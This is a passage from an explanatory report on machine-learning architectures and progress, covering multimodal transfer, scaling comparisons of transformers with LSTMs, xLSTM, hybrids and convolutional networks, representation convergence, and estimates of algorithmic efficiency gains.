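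**Text and images.** Tong and colleagues found strong transfer for some visual skills. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models answered questions better than the specialised one. In navigation, models predicted what a robot would see after a movement nearly as well when navigation made up 1 percent of the training data as when it made up much more.

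These results favour the scaling view, which predicts that skills will carry over to fields with little data of their own. However, the model did not start from scratch, because its ready-made image encoder had already learned from captioned pictures to connect images with language. Text data improved image generation, but image data had little effect on text prediction. Good image generation required captioned images, and their captions made text prediction slightly worse because they differ from ordinary web writing.

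*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from 268 training runs with text, images and sound. Text and images interfered with each other, and images strongly interfered with sound. Adding sound had almost no effect on the other two. Repeating the same images or recordings more than twice brought negligible benefits, so developers cannot make up for a shortage of new data by reusing what they have. The paper's formula predicted eight of nine losses in larger or different runs to within 2.6 percent.

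The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used differently prepared images and Tong and colleagues found their clearest gains in task performance rather than in loss. Khandelwal and colleagues also fitted their formula to models with at most 8.3 billion parameters, well below the size at which Aghajanyan and colleagues found that speech and text benefit from joint training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) offers a further explanation, that shared attention promotes transfer between modalities while separate feed-forward networks prevent competition between them. If so, transfer depends on design details beyond the use of a transformer.

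Across these experiments, transfer depends heavily on what the data have in common. Reed and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained smaller versions of Gato on new tasks. Earlier training on text and images helped with a navigation game whose pictures looked natural. It did not help with balancing a pole, and it hurt performance on an assembly task that involved no images. On an Atari boxing game with unusual graphics, a model with no earlier training did best. These results fit the content view better than the idea of one general ability that grows with any training, although the gain on sequences of grey pixels is harder to explain by shared content.

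### Mathematics and code

Mathematics and code need less adaptation than images, because people already write both as sequences of symbols. A language model can learn them with the same tokenizer and training loss it uses for prose, so success with them is weaker evidence that the architecture is general than success with images.

AI models' success in mathematics is still remarkable. When the research organisation Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models. The scores come from slightly different tests,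 because Epoch had corrected the benchmark that June and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but corrections on that scale cannot account for most of the rise.

This is strong evidence against the expectation that current methods would stall at school or university mathematics. It is weaker evidence on whether an idea is missing, because the missing-insight version also predicts success where developers can check answers automatically. It also cannot show how much of the success is due to the transformer. OpenAI and its main competitors do not publish their architectures, and Khandelwal and colleagues describe the training of leading multimodal systems as largely a trade secret. The designs that developers do disclose show a trend towards mixtures of experts.

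### What remains specialised

The open research models, and a few well-known systems in other fields, show which parts still differ from domain to domain.

| Domain | Specialised part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Tokenizer | A vocabulary of about 131,000 fragments in Khandelwal and colleagues' models |
| Images as input | Encoder or image tokenizer | Aghajanyan and colleagues turned each image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 |
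| Images as output | Diffusion loss and a decoder that produces pixels | Tong and colleagues' joint model |
| Speech | Speech tokenizer | A separate network that produced 50 tokens per second for Aghajanyan and colleagues |
| Robots | Codes or output layers for movements | Gato's 1,024 bins |
| Proteins | Modules for pairs of amino acids and three-dimensional shape | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 |
| Mathematics | External tools and proof checkers | Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof |

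The *diffusion loss* differs most from predicting the next token. During training, the program mixes an image's numbers with random noise, and the model learns to predict the image minus the noise. If one number in the image is 4, the noise is 0, and the mixture is one quarter image and three quarters noise, the model receives 1 and should predict 4. The loss is the square of its error. To create a picture, Tong and colleagues' program starts from pure noise and takes 25 small steps in the directions the model predicts. The same transformer handles text and images, but its training objective is different for each.

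A proof checker is a different sort of addition because it sits outside the network. It can reject an invalid proof regardless of how the model found it, and developers can use its results as rewards in training. When a model uses a proof checker, some of the model's reliability comes from software that people wrote by hand.

Most of these parts hold knowledge about one kind of data, so they are not insights in the sense used here. They show that developers still add methods for each field, as the content view predicts. But the additions are small compared with the separate systems that came before, and some are disappearing. *OmniActor* (2025) notes that the 2024 agent for robots, games and computer screens used a special tokenizer for its actions. Tong and colleagues wrote navigation commands as ordinary text, with no special part.

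The division between text and images has changed from a rule set by hand to one that the model learns, which is what one of Hanson's readers expected to see if systems were really becoming simpler. Shukor and colleagues found that a router that learned where to send each token did better than a fixed rule that sent words to one set of experts and image patches to another. Tong and colleagues also got their best results from learned routing, though their mixture-of-experts models had many more parameters in total than the alternatives, which probably explains part of the gain.

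So far, trained image encoders have helped more with generating images than with reading them. Shukor and colleagues could replace the encoder in a model that reads images with a single matrix, with little or no loss in performance. Tong and colleagues generated clearly better images with a trained encoder than with raw pixels, although they think the results from raw pixels could improve with more computing power.

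## Do other architectures do as well at the same scale?

The transformer has spread to images, sound and robots, but it has also had far more computing power and tuning than its rivals. One of them might have done as well with the same resources, so the transformer's spread doesn't show that its design is the reason for its success. The fairest test is to train different designs on the same data with the same amount of computation and compare the results.

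### The rivals

Every design needs some way to move information between parts of the input. Transformers use attention for this. Most newer alternatives replace only attention and keep the stack of layers and the feed-forward networks.

A recurrent network summarizes the tokens it has read so far in a fixed-size set of numbers called its state. The best-known kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), uses learned gates to control how much of the state to keep and how much to overwrite. In older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip can't process all the positions of a text at once.

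Convolutional networks can slide small filters along text as well as across images. Each layer combines only nearby positions, so distant positions can affect each other only after several layers.

MLP-Mixer, from 2021, uses two small feed-forward networks instead of attention or convolution. One mixes information across positions, and the other works within each position. After training, the weights that mix positions stay the same for every input, whereas attention computes new ones for each input.

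With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention drops the exponential from the formula for the attention weights, so the program can add each new key and value to a running total and apply the next query to that total. This makes it a recurrent network, as *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) explains. With keys and values of length d, its state always has d² + d numbers, or 16,512 when d is 128. An ordinary attention head of that size stores 256 numbers for every token, so it stores more than linear attention from the 65th token on.

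State-space models such as Mamba also have a fixed-size state. They update it linearly, by scaling the old state and adding new information. In Mamba, the current token determines how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. Hardware can compute many linear steps in parallel, which removes the main disadvantage of the LSTM.

Hybrids combine layers of ordinary attention with layers of a cheaper kind. The cheaper kind is often Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that stores values under keys. If the state holds a value s under some key, and a new value v arrives with the same key, one version of the layer replaces s with

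α(1 − 2β)s + v

where α and β lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the token. When β is 0.5, the old value disappears and v takes its place. When β is close to 1, the old value changes sign, which gives the layer an easy way to follow a switch that someone keeps turning on and off.

### Constant gaps and growing gaps

One design can be worse than another by a constant factor or by a growing one. Suppose the losses of two designs both fall as C^(−0.05), where C is training computation, but the second design's loss is always 5 percent higher. The second design then needs 1.05^(1/0.05), or about 2.7, times as much computation to match the first, whatever the budget.

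Now suppose the first design's loss falls as C^(−0.05) and the second's as C^(−0.045), in units where the two losses are equal at C = 1. To match the first design's loss at budget C, the second needs a budget C′ for which C′^0.045 = C^0.05. That gives C′ ≈ C^1.11, so the second design needs about C^0.11 times the first's budget.

| First design's computation | How many times as much the second needs |
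|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.2 |
| 10⁶ | 4.6 |
| 10⁹ | 10 |

A developer can make up for a constant-factor disadvantage with a larger budget, but a disadvantage that grows with scale eventually rules a design out, even if it did well in small tests. If the transformer's scaling exponent is better than its rivals', its design contains something that matters more as models grow, whereas if only the constant differs, the transformer is one of several designs that would have worked.

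### The older designs fell behind

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs trained on the same data. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones, where a good prediction uses more of the text before it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 fell with computation C as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The exponents imply that this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its exponent, which was −0.089 with the older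 parts.

This is the best evidence that the transformer was more than a convenient choice, but it comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTMs had one layer (a two-layer version did worse) and mostly used settings from before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on how to scale up LSTMs and acknowledge that careful tuning at every size might improve the exponent.

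Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, training more than 100 models, including several variants of the transformer. Some variants beat the standard design at particular sizes, but none improved as quickly with more computation. Performer, an early form of linear attention, did especially badly. Increasing its size from 224 million to 739 million parameters reduced its loss only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

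Equal loss didn't mean equal ability. Three of their models reached a loss of 1.61, but after further training they scored very differently on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

| Model | Parameters | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 738 million | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence between layers | 2.9 billion | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 58.9 |

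Many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Attention does this directly, and Tay and colleagues think convolutions are poorly equipped for it. The study may still be unfair to the other architectures, because all the models used nearly the same training recipe, which came from an earlier transformer.

### Convolutional networks caught up in vision

The Vision Transformer matched the best convolutional network with less training compute. Two years later, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that could compete with a leading family of vision transformers. Researchers had studied many of its design choices separately over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them.

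In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the common belief that convolutional networks lose their advantage when there is enough data. They trained convolutional networks on a very large collection of labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. Loss fell as a power law with training compute, and the networks matched published results for vision transformers trained with similar compute. The best one classified 90.4 percent of ImageNet images correctly.

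The comparison used other teams' results for the transformers and covered only image classification. It still weakens the case that attention was essential in vision, because a convolutional network uses fixed filters and has no equivalent of queries or keys.

### Recurrence returns in language

Newer recurrent designs do much better than the LSTM did. The largest comparison is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which tests xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM with a linear update rule. It covers 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. At every budget tested, xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2.

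With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. If these values are exact, xLSTM's advantage shrinks by about 13 percent with each tenfold increase in computation. But the transformer's exponent varied between 0.047 and 0.050 as the ratio of tokens to parameters changed, so the difference may be noise.

Much of xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation than a transformer of the same size. The training texts were 8,192 tokens long, and attention takes a lot of computation at that length, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model by using xLSTM. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best models' losses against model size instead of computation, the two designs fell close to a single line. The group includes developers of xLSTM. They measured only loss, so their results don't show whether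 xLSTM would also match the transformer's abilities.

The most informative study of hybrids is *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), in which Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented transformer, with Gated DeltaNet. They kept the size and training nearly the same and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, with 49 percent fewer.

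The table gives scores after pretraining, after a second stage called mid-training, and after training on long texts. RULER tests whether a model can use information from a long text, and MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Stage and test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Pretraining: code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mid-training: mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
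| Mid-training: code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Mid-training: MMLU Pro | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Long texts: RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Long texts: RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Merrill and colleagues report a 14-point gain on the longest RULER test, but more than half of that comes from a different way of handling token positions. The results in the table use the same position handling for both models. Mid-training also differed slightly between the models in data and batch size, so the pretraining results are the cleaner comparison. Olmo 3 was already a compromise on full attention, because the layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced could attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

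Other developers have trained hybrids too. Merrill and colleagues mention an early Mamba-based one by Waleffe and colleagues in 2024, and later ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. The largest of these efforts reached 9 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. According to Merrill and colleagues, researchers still haven't agreed that the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

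### Which pattern the data show

To test whether the hybrid's advantage is constant, Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, under identical conditions. They fitted separate exponents for parameters and training tokens.

| Comparison with a transformer | Transformer's exponent | Rival's exponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues), computation | 0.093 | 0.067 | Grows in the transformer's favour |
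| xLSTM (Beck and colleagues), computation | 0.050 | 0.047 | Roughly constant, in xLSTM's favour |
| Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues), parameters | 0.252 | 0.226 | No clear difference in exponent |
| Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues), tokens | 0.213 | 0.219 | No clear difference in exponent |

Exponents are comparable only within a row, because the formulas differ between rows. Old recurrent networks fall further behind the transformer as budgets grow, while modern rivals seem to differ from it by a roughly constant factor of less than about two.

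Merrill and colleagues' results don't establish that the hybrid's advantage is a constant factor. They found a statistically clear advantage only when they assumed that both designs had the same exponents, 0.22 for both parameters and tokens. Under that assumption, the part of the loss that depends on data has a coefficient of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to bring that part equally low. But this calculation can't test whether the exponents are equal, because it assumes they are. When they let the exponents vary, the projected saving grew from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but the uncertainty range at a budget of 10²² operations included the possibility of no advantage.

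There is a theoretical reason to expect equal exponents. Merrill and colleagues build on a model in which predicting text consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare. The task of rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), and a network learns it after seeing T relevant tokens. After D tokens, the network has learned all tasks up to a rank n, for which D × n^(−(a+1)) is about T. The tasks beyond n still cause errors, and their total frequency is proportional to n^(−a). Substituting for n gives

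remaining loss ∝ (T/D)^(a/(a+1))

On this account, the exponent depends only on a, which describes the data. A better architecture can lower T, which changes the constant but not the exponent. Halving T has the same effect as doubling the data.

Merrill and colleagues call this a simplified picture, and it doesn't readily explain two results. The first is the LSTM's smaller exponent. The second is that a Gated DeltaNet that can't flip signs improved just as quickly with scale, even though it is less powerful in theory. Merrill and colleagues had expected hybrids to need fewer examples because attention and recurrence together can represent more kinds of computation.

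### Copying and retrieval

Models with a fixed-size memory can't hold everything in a long enough list, because a finite state can distinguish only a finite number of histories. This weakness mostly doesn't show up in average loss. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration would store 512 megabytes of keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte, whatever the length.

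Merrill and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jelassi and colleagues, among others, for the finding that recurrent networks struggle to copy and recall text. They tested this with small models that read a list of zeros and ones and then reported one entry. The transformer was nearly perfect. A purely recurrent model built from Gated DeltaNet was right 83 percent of the time with 64 entries and 68 percent with 128, when guessing would give 50 percent. Yet in their scaling study, the same kind of model had a lower loss on ordinary text than a transformer with the same computation. A model can predict most words in ordinary text without looking up an exact item from far back, so failing at retrieval raises its average loss only slightly.

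Transformers had the opposite weakness. When a short program changed the values of its variables, the transformer's accuracy on the final values fell quickly as the number of changes grew, while the recurrent model stayed nearly perfect. The hybrid did well on both tests. It also succeeded on a harder test that required tracking changes to a set of positions and then looking up the list entry at one of them. The transformer and the recurrent model both got worse on that test as the lists grew.

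These results suggest that attention and recurrence are different tools and that neither makes the other unnecessary. Hanson expected broad systems to combine many tools, and he could cite hybrids as a small example, although they combine only two kinds of layer, not thousands.

### The part played by hardware

The transformer may also have become dominant because its parallel design suited the available chips. Researchers can run fewer experiments with a slower design, so they learn less about how to tune it.

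*Associative-State Universal Transformers* (2026) describes a model of about 174,000 parameters that kept attention but replaced the feed-forward network with a recurrent part. In one run, it predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size but trained roughly 30 times more slowly, at around 14,000 tokens per second, partly because nobody had written optimised code for the new part. The experiment is too small to show which design is better at scale, but it shows how a promising idea can look impractical before engineers have worked on it.

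Hardware can't account for all of the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, and the LSTM still fell behind. The hardware advantage can also disappear, as it did in early speed tests where Olmo Hybrid trained at least as fast as Olmo 3.

Caution among laboratories adds to the transformer's lead. Tay and colleagues advise against risking an expensive training run on a design that drastically changes attention, and they suggest that this risk may explain why the best language models of 2022 used fairly standard transformers. The advice makes sense for any one laboratory, but if every laboratory follows it, they will rarely test other architectures at the largest sizes, and the transformer's dominance there becomes poor evidence that it is the best design.

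### Do different networks learn the same thing?

If the choice of design matters little, different networks might also organise what they learn in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, the lists of numbers they use to represent things become more alike, even when the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes their test as measuring whether two models place similar items close together.

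One such measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose researchers give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten others that each model places nearest to it. If the two models' lists share four items on average, the overlap is 40 percent, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Part of the evidence turned out to be an artefact. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs, and the highest of 900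 noisy scores will look high even if the networks have nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores chance alone would produce. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about neighbours, but the trend largely vanished for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that even among close neighbours, the models agreed on which items were near but not on how near. It adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

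Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenge the correction in turn in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that applying it to the best pair of layers can itself remove a global trend, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The agreement about neighbours has held up under both rounds of criticism, so it is the safer finding.

Similar representations across models are limited evidence about minds in general. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that they don't establish a single underlying reality, and makes the more modest claim that models may converge on the same statistical structure in their observations. Photographs and captions share a lot of structure because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. The similarity also doesn't show whether capabilities come from content or from scaling, because models with overlapping content should resemble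 each other and good general learners should find the same patterns.

### What near-equality means for the three views

These comparisons most weaken the claim that the transformer was the one key insight. Recurrent and hybrid models now match or beat it on loss, and convolutional networks match it at classifying images. But the recurrent and hybrid models aren't fully independent of the transformer, since xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet both use queries, keys and values, and hybrids keep some ordinary attention. The essential idea may be a broader one, a memory that the network searches by content, in a form that hardware can train in parallel. Convolutional networks show that vision, at least, doesn't require such a memory.

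The scaling view fits most of this evidence, since it implies that any design people can keep enlarging should do about as well. The LSTM and Performer are exceptions, because people can enlarge both but neither kept up.

The content view also implies that different architectures trained on the same data should perform alike, and the LSTM's growing disadvantage on identical text is evidence against it. The later history of linear attention fits the content view better. Performer improved slowly with size in 2022, but the gated layers of 2025 and 2026 are competitive, after researchers added rules for forgetting and overwriting. No study here compares Performer with these newer layers directly, but the improvement looks more like a series of refinements than a single discovery.

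People who think an insight is missing can accept that architectures perform about equally well, because they expect all current designs to share the same limits. The largest savings in these studies are around a factor of two, far from the thousandfold drop in data that would suggest a new principle of learning. That is mild evidence that rearranging the network won't supply the missing idea. The studies barely test Marblestone's proposal that the gap lies in the training signals, because all their language models learned mainly by predicting text.

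## How many improvements lie between the 2017 transformer and current models?

Each rival in those comparisons replaced one or two parts of the transformer. Developers of leading models have changed many parts at once and added training stages that the 2017 model lacked.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and can read a million tokens at once. DeepSeek still calls the design a transformer. The table lists the main changes since 2017, the first three of which are now standard in transformers.

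| Part | Change since 2017 | Idea or engineering? | Why people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Rescales numbers before each step instead of after it, with a simpler formula (RMSNorm) | Engineering | Deep networks are harder to train without it |
| Position encoding | Rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position | Engineering | It helps with any kind of sequence |
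| Gating | One part of the feed-forward network multiplies another and so controls it (SwiGLU) | Engineering | Gating is a general idea, but LSTMs already had it |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks | General idea | It dates from 2017 and mainly saves computation |
| Attention | Compresses stored keys and values | Engineering | Longer texts make new tasks possible |
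| Links between layers | Several parallel lists of numbers instead of one | Engineering | It changes how all layers communicate |
| Prediction target | Several future tokens instead of one | General idea | The training signal changes only a little |
| Optimizer | Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, replaces Adam for many of them | General idea | Adam already worked well |
| Number formats | Stores expert weights in 4 bits | Engineering | Few would dispute this one |
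| Data filtering | Programs choose which web text to keep | Both | The method is general, but each filter is knowledge about some kind of text |
| Instruction tuning | Trains on demonstrations and human preferences | General idea | It may only bring out what pretraining taught |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Rewards answers that pass an automatic test | General idea | The method is old, and each field needs its own tests |
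| Long reasoning | The model writes out its working before answering | General idea | It may be inseparable from the training that rewards it |
| Tool use | The model runs programs and reads the results | Both | The loop is general, but each tool is separate software |

This gives six general ideas and two partial ones. A stricter judge might keep only instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with long reasoning, because these two changed what people could use a model for.

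Many of the other changes make an older idea work at a larger size. A standard transformer layer adds its output to a single running list of numbers. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several lists and mixes them with a learned matrix. An earlier version often made training unstable. If the mixing enlarged the numbers by 10 percent per layer, they would be about 300 times as large after 60 layers. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring the matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one.

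Few of the details seem essential. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares five open models, including DeepSeek-V4's predecessor, and finds that they all share only one component, the SiLU activation function. Developers also keep making small changes. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published a few months after V4, DeepSeek applied Muon separately to each attention head and reported better results, as the developers of two other models had done.

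### How researchers measure the gains

*The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, notes that a release shows what a complete model can do. To find out what one part contributes, researchers run an *ablation*, training the model again without that part. They often express the result as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training computation the old method needs to match the new one.

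*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developers require such a test for every change to the training recipe, data mixture or number format. They train a baseline at several sizes and fit a scaling law to its losses to estimate how much computation the baseline would need to reach any given loss. If a changed model reaches some loss with 2 × 10²¹ operations and the baseline would need 3 × 10²¹, the multiplier is 1.5. They accept a change only if it helps reliably at every size. Small gains could compound, since twenty independent improvements of 10 percent each would give a multiplier of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

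To measure progress across the field, researchers compare models from different years and estimate how fast the computation needed for a fixed score has fallen. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months.

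Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, estimates a factor of about 6 per year, with ranges for different model families running from about 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached falls.

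These estimates measure different things. Ho's 2024 study covered only pretraining up to 2023, while MIRI looked at 2023 to 2025, included post-training and drew its trend line through the most efficient models at each date. The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends on how much extra computation helps within one model family. The smaller that effect, the larger the share of overall improvement the paper attributes to better software.

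*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can also inflate catch-up estimates. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training computation, but the 3 percent leaves out the computation used to train BERT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason.

The data are also thin. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, a rival released about a month earlier, with about a fifth of the computation. Compounded monthly, that gain would be an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and he concedes that a bias in his 2024 method may have made its estimate of the rate up to nine times too high.

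### A few large changes or many small ones?

A yearly rate combines every improvement, so it can't show how many there were. Gundlach and colleagues tried to break the total down by changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring the computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
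| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU gating instead of an ungated function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the older formula | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains predicts a total gain of 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all of these changes together, the difference was only 1.33×. They compare reversing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the mismatch makes the modern engine look more valuable than it was. The 1.33× figure is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. Comparing individual training runs would have given 2.7×.

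Even switching from the LSTM to a modern transformer improved compute efficiency only 7.9 times at this small size. Adding other studies' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raises the total gain to about 76 times. The rate of progress Ho estimated in 2024 implied a gain of about 22,000 times.

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from two changes whose benefits grow with computation: the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and the Chinchilla study's correction to Kaplan's advice on dividing a training budget between parameters and data. They calculated the correction's value without training new models, by assuming Chinchilla's formula is true and working out how much computation a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. The table gives their estimates at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

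| Source of gain | Compute multiplier | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms, because the gains multiply. For the transformer, the calculation is ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 0.72.

This is the most direct evidence that a few changes mattered far more than the rest, but the largest of them is the 2017 transformer. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves only about a tenfold gain between that transformer and the models of 2023. The Chinchilla correction accounts for more than half of that gain on a log scale, and it fixed a mistake from 2020, so it's hard to call it a new idea about learning. The remaining factor of 2.6 is roughly 1.33, for all the small refinements together, multiplied by the factor of 2 for mixture of experts that Gundlach and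 colleagues took from other studies.

Byrnes relies heavily on these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably contributed less than a factor of 10 in total, though he stresses that he has never trained a language model. He thinks this record supports the idea that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do, which fits his expectation that large further gains need a different approach.

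### Objections and later evidence

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The LSTM runs used fewer than about 10¹⁷ operations, so the claim about 2023 budgets extends the curves by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that if the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at the small end held fixed, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

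The total also changed between versions of the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier version, in which the total gain was 6,930 times, including a factor of 2,700 from changes that depend on scale. The total later fell by half, but the share from the two large changes fell only from 89 to 88 percent. In both versions, the gain that does not depend on scale is only about 2.6 times over 11 years, or 9 percent a year.

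The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose a transformer is 50 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 compute budgets and 500 times as efficient at 2025 budgets. A company that only enlarged its transformers between those years would seem to have improved its algorithms tenfold when compared with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency against LSTMs, but nothing against ordinary transformers. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries may therefore have come from the transformer alone, because its advantage grew with compute budgets.

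*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs. It models an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only with enough computation to exploit it. In that case, many improvements could depend on scale, and small experiments would miss them.

Mixture of experts may be one example. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 review by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that estimate its multiplier, one at 7 for 10²² operations and the other at 20 for 10²⁰. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the gain since the 2017 transformer from about 10 to about 33. It would also make mixture of experts the largest item, which would strengthen the case for a few large changes.

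The study by Gundlach and colleagues captures little of the gain from better data, because they measured loss on one fixed collection of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of representative model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a gain of a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was about 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so the two overlap.

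This only partly supports the content view's emphasis on data. The best collection came from the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which text would improve a model. That is a general method for selecting content rather than new knowledge about a particular field. Patel and Han also warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from careful selection. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all.

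*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that algorithmic progress shared across companies raised efficiency about 7.5-fold, while the training computation of the top models rose almost 5,000-fold. Efficiency varied widely between individual models. In mathematics, models at the 90th percentile were 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th, perhaps because some developers had targeted the subject.

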